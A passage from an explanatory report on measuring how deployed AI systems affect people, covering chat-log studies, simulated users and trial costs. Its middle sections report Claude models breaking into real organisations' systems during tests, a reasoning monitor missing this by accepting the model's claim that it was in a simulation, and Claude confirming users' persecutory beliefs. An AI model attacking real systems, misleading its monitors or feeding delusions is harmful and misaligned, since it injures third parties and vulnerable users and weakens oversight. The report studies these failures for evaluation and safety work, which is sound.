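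This accuracy is enough to show that people use Claude more often to build websites and apps than to plan holidays. Putting 3% of conversations in the wrong group would hardly change Clio's ranking of common uses, but the same error rate would make the result useless for a harm that occurs in one conversation in a thousand.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of trouble.

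| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Of the two figures for suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, The Decoder calculated that about 560,000 people a week might show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million might show signs of suicidal planning.

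These figures show that a great many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, so it matters how it responds to them. They don't establish that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal, and OpenAI had no comparison group of similar people who didn't use a chatbot.

OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced the rate of unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. This estimate is a process measure, because it compares ChatGPT's replies with OpenAI's own guidelines and doesn't track what happened to the users. The guidelines are also open to dispute, since clinicians who rated replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

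### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user later believed or did.

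A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. In some of these, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, though each kind occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis.

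The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up around 40% of all conversations, which lowered the overall rate. A chatbot that people used mainly for companionship could have a much higher overall rate, even if it ran on the same model.

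Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's advice in ways they regretted. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, and later said the message didn't sound like them.

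Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. But that assumes the model rarely flags harm where there is none. The confidence interval for the 0.048% figure is narrow (0.045% to 0.052%) because the sample is large, but it doesn't account for the model's classification errors.

The two companies' figures also have different denominators. If someone has 20 conversations in a week and mentions suicide in one, that counts as one user out of one, but one conversation out of 20 and perhaps one message out of 200. OpenAI's 0.07% of users and Anthropic's 0.076% of conversations therefore look similar by coincidence.

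### Why false alarms can outnumber real cases

Suppose 0.05% of conversations involve a particular harm, and a model checks a million of them. There are 500 real cases, and the model finds 90% of them, or 450. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. Of the 1,450 flagged conversations, 31% are real cases. If researchers report the share that the model flagged, they get 0.145%, almost three times the true rate.

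Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the model is wrong. If p is the true rate, s is the share of real cases the model finds and f is its false-positive rate, then:

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (share flagged − f)/(s − f)

A small error in f can greatly change the estimated rate of harm. With the correct f, 0.1%, the formula gives the true rate of 0.05%. If researchers think f is 0.05%, they get an estimate of 0.11%, about twice the true rate. If they think f is 0.14%, they get 0.006%, which makes the harm look almost absent.

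Measuring f precisely takes a lot of reading. By the calculation used earlier for road deaths, estimating a rare rate to within 20% requires about 96 events, so with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, people would have to read about 96,000 harmless conversations. Reading a sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. A sample of 300 of the 1,450 would put the share of real cases at 31%, give or take 5 percentage points. But this method doesn't show how many cases the model missed, and it requires people to read the conversations that users would probably most want to keep private.

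OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Counting users instead of messages makes it worse, because each message a user sends is another chance for a false alarm. If one flagged message were enough to count a user, and the model wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, about 0.1% of people who sent 100 messages a week would be counted by mistake. That is more than the 0.07% OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania.

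Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of their model's ratings were within one level of people's ratings on a four-level scale. By that measure, a model that rated a moderate case as severe would still count as agreeing. The model could therefore agree this often and still produce enough false positives to badly distort a figure of 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their results as precise estimates. The differences between topics are more reliable, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% can't explain a gap between 8% and less than 1%.

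### User ratings and the rise over time

Sharma and colleagues looked for trends in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025.

Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but Sharma and colleagues don't think that fully explains the rise, which was gradual. The rise could also be a selection effect. If better models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will click thumbs down to complain about bad code. Troubling personal conversations would then make up a larger share of rated conversations even if they had become no more common.

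Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. A company that judged its chatbot by user ratings could therefore make the chatbot more harmful while the ratings improved. The Kenyan patients who seemed satisfied with inappropriate medicines are a similar case.

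### What a randomised trial could add

Conversation records also can't separate a chatbot's effect on people from differences between the people who use it. If heavy users are lonelier than other users, the chatbot may be making them lonelier, or lonely people may be turning to it for company.

In 2025, Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They used software to search more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. They also ran a four-week randomised trial with about 1,000 people, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports in detail.

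In both approaches, people who used ChatGPT the most were more likely to report signs of emotional dependence on it. In the trial's week-by-week analysis, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day were also lonelier, socialised less and showed more problematic use, but the differences were small. An extra standard deviation of daily use was associated with a loneliness score 0.03 points higher, after allowing for earlier loneliness.

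This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers didn't randomise how long people used ChatGPT. Someone whose partner has just moved out might start chatting for two hours a day because they are lonely, and they would contribute to the same correlation in a trial as in OpenAI's records.

Researchers needed the trial to compare different ways of using ChatGPT because, in ordinary records, people have chosen whether to type or speak, and those who speak may differ from those who type. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, to speak to a chatbot with a neutral voice or to speak to one with an engaging voice. They also assigned some to discuss personal subjects, some to discuss impersonal ones and the rest to discuss whatever they liked.

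The week-by-week analysis found no statistically significant difference between these groups in loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use. For example, emotional dependence was 0.05 points lower with the engaging voice than with text, but the confidence interval (about −0.11 to 0.01) includes zero. Another analysis in the same paper suggested that voice was somewhat better than text for light users but not for heavy users. That result is harder to interpret because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

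Researchers in the trial also asked the same people about their loneliness and social lives as the weeks passed, which seldom come up in a chat. On average, participants became slightly less lonely each week but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so either change might have happened without it. To find out whether chatbots make people lonelier, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to go without one. Recruiting people for that can be hard, as METR found in its second coding trial.

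### Searching agents' records for break-ins

Records of AI agents usually contain every action the agent took and much of the reasoning it wrote along the way, as well as any conversation. In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the tests connected.

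The earlier search had missed some transcripts. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and described a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

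A useful failure rate would include only the runs where a model had real internet access and a reason to attack something outside the test. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not such a rate, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything. Likewise, Waymo's crash rate would be meaningless if it included the hours its cars spend parked.

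Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had treated them mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Critics noticed that it had made a similar argument to Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms, which includes a letter in which Anthropic blamed the faulty set-up rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

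For the September assessment, Anthropic used the transcripts to restart the model from points partway through the most serious incident, and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions didn't change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had recklessly continued with its task, but found no attempt by the model to hide its actions or pursue a goal of its own.

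The experiments also made another model's good behaviour less reassuring. That model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so stopping may have been luck. A transcript records only one of the ways a model might have acted, and rerunning the model gives some idea of the others.

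### Why the tests and monitors gave little warning

Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that its models could behave this badly. No test had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since simulated the most serious incident. The model involved took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do to a real target.

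Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught them reliably. Another kind, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. This is worse than an ordinary miss because the same faulty reasoning that leads a model to do harm can also hide the harm from the monitor.

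### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Whether monitoring works is central to the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report covered the period to 15 July and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means a model acts on aims or habits its developers didn't intend.

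METR examined that rating in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so a rating for July 2026 is weak evidence about the risk from models in 2027.

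METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. A reassuring result is weak evidence if the methods would give one whether or not the risk was higher. For example, if a model has a 20% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and a company's checks pass 95% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones, a pass lowers that chance only to about 16%. If the checks pass only 5% of dangerous models, a pass lowers it to about 1%.

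Nobody knows the real values for Anthropic's checks, but METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins independently. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and to employees, who may share confidential information.

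## Simulated users in place of people: the medical advice experiment

Conversation records exist only for models that people have already used, so researchers normally have to recruit people to see how well a new chatbot works for them. The most direct way to automate this is to have a second language model play the user, which is now common in tests of customer-service agents, coding tools and medical chatbots. One study of medical advice ran the same test with real people and with simulated patients, and the simulated patients made the chatbots look much more helpful than they were.

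### How a simulated user works

To simulate a user, researchers give a model written instructions about whom to play and what that person wants, then pass messages between it and the chatbot until the task is over. In the medical study, they told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge and gave it a description of the patient's symptoms. It had to use everyday language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It then chatted with another model until it had answered two questions about the patient's illness.

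The test with human participants took nearly eight weeks, after three pilot studies and an ethics review. The researchers had to replace 98 participants because the chatbots had stopped responding, and another 13 because a software error had put them in more than one group. A further 493 people started but didn't finish. Simulated patients don't need to give consent and don't drop out. Using them saves little money, since the human participants earned £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. It mainly saves time and organisation, which matters most to a company that wants to test a new version every few weeks.

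*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) used simulated users to repeat an earlier study of how people rely on language models. AI research agents helped substantially with the experiments and the writing.

### The experiment with real people

Bean, Payne and colleagues published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on which of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, was right for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

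The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

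When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in under 44.2%.

Chatbot users chose the right care about as often as the control group, but they were clearly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users succeeded about a third of the time, the control group succeeded about 47% of the time. The paper's abstract describes both results as no better than the control group's.

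The scoring may explain part of the gap between the models alone and the people using them. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was much smaller for the level of care, which is a fairer comparison because each answer named only one level.

### Where the information was lost

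Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often the chatbots had mentioned a relevant condition. GPT-4o did so in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The average is about 26 percentage points below what the models achieved with the full text, so errors arose as people described the symptoms and the models interpreted them. The share of participants who named a relevant condition in their final answer was at least another 34 points lower. At most about half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition went on to name one.

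Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The researchers also read 30 conversations in full. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The chatbots also made mistakes, including one that recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

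In one example, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the person who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important clue, so the difference in advice wasn't arbitrary, but a doctor would have asked the other person about it.

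*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests with ready-made cases skip the work of collecting the facts, because the case writer has already done it. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases after only reading the referral letter and questioning the patient.

### Invented cases and models from 2024

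This was a controlled experiment with real people, not a deployment study, because none of the participants were ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, notes in CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people may ask about made-up symptoms differently from how they would ask about their own. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts and may describe it better than a participant who is paid £2.25 and may only skim the description. But real patients can also be frightened or confused, so it is hard to tell whether they would do better or worse. The comparison with the control group is still fair, since everyone worked from the same invented cases.

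The models are also old, since participants used them between August and October 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNA Lifestyle that the models now behind ChatGPT are significantly better at health questions. But more medical knowledge alone wouldn't help users much with naming conditions, because the 2024 models could already do this 95% of the time when they had all the facts. To help more, newer models would have to ask better questions and make the important suggestion harder to miss.

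Tests of newer models have had mixed results, and most do not include a user. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* gave 45 cases to 16 ChatGPT models, ten times each, and found that newer models were no better overall. The best, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 78% of the time. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which the product recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice was also much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when the case mentioned friends or relatives playing down the symptoms.

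A large trial in China came closer to repeating the experiment. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), 6,360 people were to diagnose one of 48 cases, first unaided and then with a DeepSeek model or a search engine. Recording a first guess lets the researchers measure how much each tool changes people's minds. The trial ended in July 2025, but the registry entry had no results when it was last updated that November. The trial's models date from early 2025 or before, so even a clear result wouldn't settle how well people do with the chatbots of late 2026.

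### What the simulated patients got wrong

Bean and colleagues ran 300 conversations with simulated patients, ten for each combination of scenario and chatbot. The table compares the results. The control group's figure for conditions is the estimate calculated above.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
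| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Real people without them (control) | About 47% | About 43% |

Real people who used the chatbots were worse at working out what was wrong with them than the control group was. A company that compared its simulated patients with the same control group would have concluded that chatbots help people do this.

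Besides being too optimistic, the simulation did poorly at showing which scenarios cause people trouble. The researchers fitted a line to predict people's scores from the simulated scores on the ten scenarios. For the level of care, the slope was 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that if simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored about 10 points higher. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation gave no useful indication of where people would struggle.

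The slopes for the level of care may understate the agreement. Simulated scores were nearly always 0% or 100%, while averages over dozens of people are rarely so extreme. If people's scores were spread half as widely as the simulated ones, a slope of 0.33 would correspond to a moderately good correlation of 0.66. The margins of error are also large because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot. The slope for GPT-4o could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.58.

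In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong. Ten runs therefore gave little more information than one, much as extra patients of the same doctor add little to a clustered trial. Running the simulation 10,000 times would have given a very precise estimate of how GPT-4o behaves when it plays a patient, but it would not have shown how real people behave.

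Bean and colleagues didn't test why the simulation failed, but its design suggests some reasons. GPT-4o had access to the doctors' text and could pass on every symptom, whereas a person might get bored or decide that one didn't matter. Telling it to forget its medical knowledge couldn't remove that knowledge, so it was probably better than most people at recognising a sensible suggestion. The same model, with the same instructions, also played every patient, while the real participants included people who asked only yes-or-no questions and one who seemed to hold back symptoms to test the chatbot.

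Exam scores didn't predict the human results either. The models scored above 80% on questions about some conditions where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. Some of these comparisons are rough because they use few questions. For example, only six of the 236 exam questions were about tinnitus.

### Simulated customers

Medicine may be unusually hard to simulate because patients often don't know which facts matter. A customer who wants to change a flight has a simpler job. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied simulated customers using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests for an airline or an online shop and a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout.

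They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures. Four of these compare behaviour, such as how politely customers write and how they react to mistakes. If M is how often a simulator does something and H is how often people do it, the score is:

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. The other two measures compare how often the agent succeeded and how customers rated it afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0. Separate groups of people compared with each other in the same way averaged 92.7.

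The simulators were mostly too easy to serve. They gave their details at the start, while a person might write only that they need help with a return, and they complained less when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with some simulators. Simulators also rated the service too generously. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as seeming much more human than the people who had dealt with it did.

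More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers, and neither were four models trained specifically to imitate people. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Some of its behavior became more human, but some became less human.

But the average score may rate simulators too low for some purposes. A company that only wants to know how often its agent succeeds may not care whether simulated customers are too polite. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured the gap between the agent's success rate with each simulator and its success rate with people. The typical gap was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, the closest simulator on this measure, and 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-4o was therefore almost as good a guide to the success rate as another group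 of people, although its writing style was among the least human. Some of its closeness may be luck, since it was the best of many simulators.

A simulator can also match some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English worst. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the customer, so a company could appear to improve its agent just by changing the simulator.

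### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Another approach reuses what real users wrote instead of inventing users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. Software then checks the new replies for problems, such as lying about using a tool. After release, OpenAI can run the same checks on the model's real conversations to see how accurate its forecast was.

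This has worked fairly well. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and, for one model, recorded its forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in advance. Across all the models studied, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were around ten times larger. For behaviours whose rates changed a lot between models, the replays gave better forecasts than OpenAI's usual test questions or assuming that nothing would change.

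Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, but it recognised traditional tests nearly every time.

A forecast can be accurate even if the rates are wrong, because false alarms can inflate them equally before and after the release. OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

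A more basic limit is that the recorded user can't react to the new reply. Suppose someone wrote to an old model about a terrible headache, and it told them to lie down. A new model might ask whether the headache came on suddenly. The record contains no answer, because the old model never asked. So a replay can show that the new model asks a better question, but not whether the person would have understood it, answered it correctly or gone to hospital.

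OpenAI replays only one reply at a time and reports that simulating more replies didn't noticeably improve its forecasts in early experiments. This is reasonable for faults visible in a single reply, but it wouldn't be enough for medical advice, where much of the loss happened after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition. Researchers would again need a simulated user to continue the conversation.

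Simulating the software around an agent seems easier than simulating a person. When OpenAI replayed the work of coding agents, it used another model to simulate the responses of files and programs. When the simulator had access to the original code and records of earlier responses, a model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance. A program's code largely determines its response, and the simulator can read that code, but nobody has a comparable record of what a patient will do.

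### When to trust a simulated user

Researchers can reasonably trust a simulator when they have compared it with people from the same population doing the same kind of task, and both gave the same answer to the question they care about. A simulator that predicts how often Americans succeed in changing a flight may be useless for predicting how Kenyan patients describe a fever. Agreement between several simulators doesn't replace this check, because they can share faults. For example, nearly all of them could be too cooperative.

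Checking whether simulated patients behave like real ones requires a human study, because a simulator can't supply a record of what people actually do. Asking another language model whether the simulated patients seem realistic would only compare one model's idea of a patient with another's. Machine grading of clinical notes has a similar problem, since the grader can miss the same things the notes missed.

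Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check the ranking. The closer the agents are in performance, the larger that set must be. By the rule of thumb used for the Kenyan trial, detecting a 20-point difference in success rates around 50% takes about 100 human conversations per agent, while a 5-point difference takes about 1,600. When two agents are close, checking the simulator's ranking therefore takes as many people as comparing the agents without a simulator.

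Researchers save work by reusing a simulator that has passed the check against real people, but each new version of a chatbot makes that check less relevant. A simulator that matches people well when the chatbot asks few questions might match them badly when it asks many. If a new version asks patients whether their headache came on suddenly, researchers will need real people again to find out how they answer.

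## Why the studies are costly and hard to repeat, and which steps machines can do

Simulated patients saved a lot of human work in the medical advice experiment, but they made its findings misleading. Other studies also automated some steps, usually with better results. The table shows who did each step in the main cases. For the wait, it shows who tracked the participants and for how long. A dash means the study had no such step.

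| Study | Recruiting and consent | Assigning | Using the system | Waiting | Measuring | Interpreting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish mammogram trial | Partly | Machine | Partly | Partly (two years) | People | People |
| Kenyan clinic trial | People | Partly | Partly | People (two weeks) | People | People |
| METR's first coding trial | People | Machine | Partly | People (hours) | People | People |
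| Waymo's crash comparison | – | – | Partly | Machine (years) | Partly | People |
| Sales agent on 100 websites | Partly | Machine | Partly | Machine (30 days) | Machine | People |
| Anthropic's search of 1.5 million chats | – | – | Partly | – | Partly | People |
| Medical advice, real people | People | Machine | Partly | – | Partly | People |
| Medical advice, simulated patients | – | Machine | Machine | – | Partly | People |

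Among the trials with real users, software did the most work on the shopping sites, where it assigned each visitor an agent and the order system recorded sales. It did the least in Kenya, where patients had to consent in person and report by phone whether they had recovered. Medical trials don't always need that much manual work. In Sweden, the hospital's image archive assigned 100,000 women to groups, and a cancer registry collected later diagnoses, so researchers didn't have to phone the women. The follow-up still took two years.

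Every study with real users is marked "Partly" under use, meaning machines can do only part of that step. Better software won't change that, because a radiologist, programmer or shopper has to respond to the AI system in their own way. That response is part of what the study measures, so if a machine simulated the user, the study would no longer be a deployment study.

### Where the money goes

Running the AI can be the cheapest part of a deployment study. In the Kenyan trial described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the model cost 4 cents per patient, or about $190 for the whole AI group. The rest of the trial took far more work. Research assistants turned away 6,713 people who weren't eligible, and another 322 declined. Two follow-up calls to each of the roughly 9,700 participants came to about 19,000 completed calls. Two physicians independently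 judged each problem that patients reported, and a third decided if they couldn't agree.

The trial also needed approval from an ethics committee, two counties and Kenya's national science commission. An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. The researchers had to report every serious event to the board within 48 hours.

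Some of this work grows with the number of patients. One of the researchers thought a trial would need 139,000 patients to study rare serious events. On the same schedule, that trial would require 278,000 completed calls. At five minutes each, the calls would take about 23,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work for one person. An ethics committee, by contrast, reviews the plan once, however many patients the trial has.

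Published budgets usually give only a total. EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening, has £11 million of government support and aims to include nearly 700,000 women, according to the University of Warwick's *Warwick Professor to lead cutting-edge trial using AI to catch breast cancer*. That is about £16 per woman, which is low partly because the trial invites women who already have a screening appointment (Department of Health and Social Care, *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, 2025).

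Participants cost much more when researchers have to pay for their time. METR's first coding trial took about 490 hours of developers' work at $150 an hour, or roughly $74,000 in total and $4,600 for each of the 16 developers. The developers would have done the work anyway, but few skilled programmers would record their screens and give up AI on half their tasks without pay.

Medical research projects often cost over a million pounds. Digital Health's *Oxford AI studies secure NIHR funding to tackle NHS waiting times* reports that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research awarded £8.1 million to six AI projects, an average of £1.35 million each. Evaluation can get a small share of the money for new technology. Digital Health's *DHSC awards £16 million for pioneering AI research* reports that in an earlier round, the government awarded £16 million to AI technologies and set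 aside up to £1 million to evaluate them.

### The English programme for chest X-rays and scans

A study can also become expensive because the AI system arrives late. In 2023, NHS England set up a £21 million fund to help 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts use AI on chest X-rays and CT scans. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), a University College London study by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, followed the programme. The researchers interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

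Hospitals were supposed to have contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools that December. The three regional networks that the researchers studied most closely signed theirs in March, May and September 2024. Of the 66 trusts, 24 were using the tools by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. The researchers had planned to study how staff used AI and what happened to patients, but in the first phase they mostly had to study the preparations.

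Few of the delays had to do with how well the AI read X-rays. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some losing companies disputed the decision or brought legal challenges. Trusts used different imaging systems, so technicians often had to connect the same product separately at each trust. Many trusts wouldn't accept another trust's safety and data-protection forms, and some approval committees rarely met. Progress was faster where a project manager had time to follow up with the right people.

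Ethics approval wasn't the main obstacle. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) says the first phase counted as a service evaluation, so it needed the university's approval but not the health service's research approval. The later work with patients and carers was a separate research study, listed in the Health Research Authority's *Evaluation of AI in Chest Diagnostics*.

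Missing data were a bigger problem. Trusts had to report figures from before the AI arrived to receive their funding, but only eight networks had submitted any when the researchers looked. The measures often required staff to link records from several computer systems. In Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview about the second phase, the researcher Chris Sherlaw-Johnson says he was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the AI's effects. Their ability to monitor them doesn't seem to have influenced which sites got funding.

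The second phase found that some trusts followed up more patients after introducing AI and others followed up fewer, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. AI appeared to lower costs overall, but the average gain in patients' health was negligible. The cost figures had gaps because staff had to reconstruct them afterwards.

NHS England's own account is more favourable. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* reports that the time to report on abnormal X-rays fell from about eight days to four. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but a randomised trial at five English trusts suggests that AI caused at least some of the fall. The trial also suggests that faster reporting may not help patients much. University College London Hospitals (UCLH, 2026) announced that AI sped up radiologists' reports but didn't significantly shorten the time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis.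 A patient whose X-ray moves to the front of the queue may still have to wait for a CT scan.

In June 2026 the government promised £20 million to extend the X-ray tools to every English trust by 2029, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026). The government did not wait for stronger evidence that the tools improve health.

### How models become outdated before publication

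The AI system tested in a trial is often out of date by the time the trial is published. The table shows, for three studies, the time from the first participant to publication of the main results, with examples of newer models released during that time.

| Study | First participant | Publication | Time | System tested | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish mammogram trial | April 2021 | January 2026 | 4 years 9 months | Transpara 1.7 | Later Transpara version |
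| Medical advice experiment | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 |
| Kenyan clinic trial | April 2025 | June 2026 | 14 months | GPT-4o | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 |

The delays had different causes. In Sweden, recruitment, follow-up and late registry entries took more than four of the nearly five years. In Kenya, the last patient's two-week period ended on 30 July 2025, and publication came 11 months later. The researchers submitted the paper in December, and the journal accepted it in June. Faster analysis and peer review could have saved most of the time in Kenya but only a few months in Sweden.

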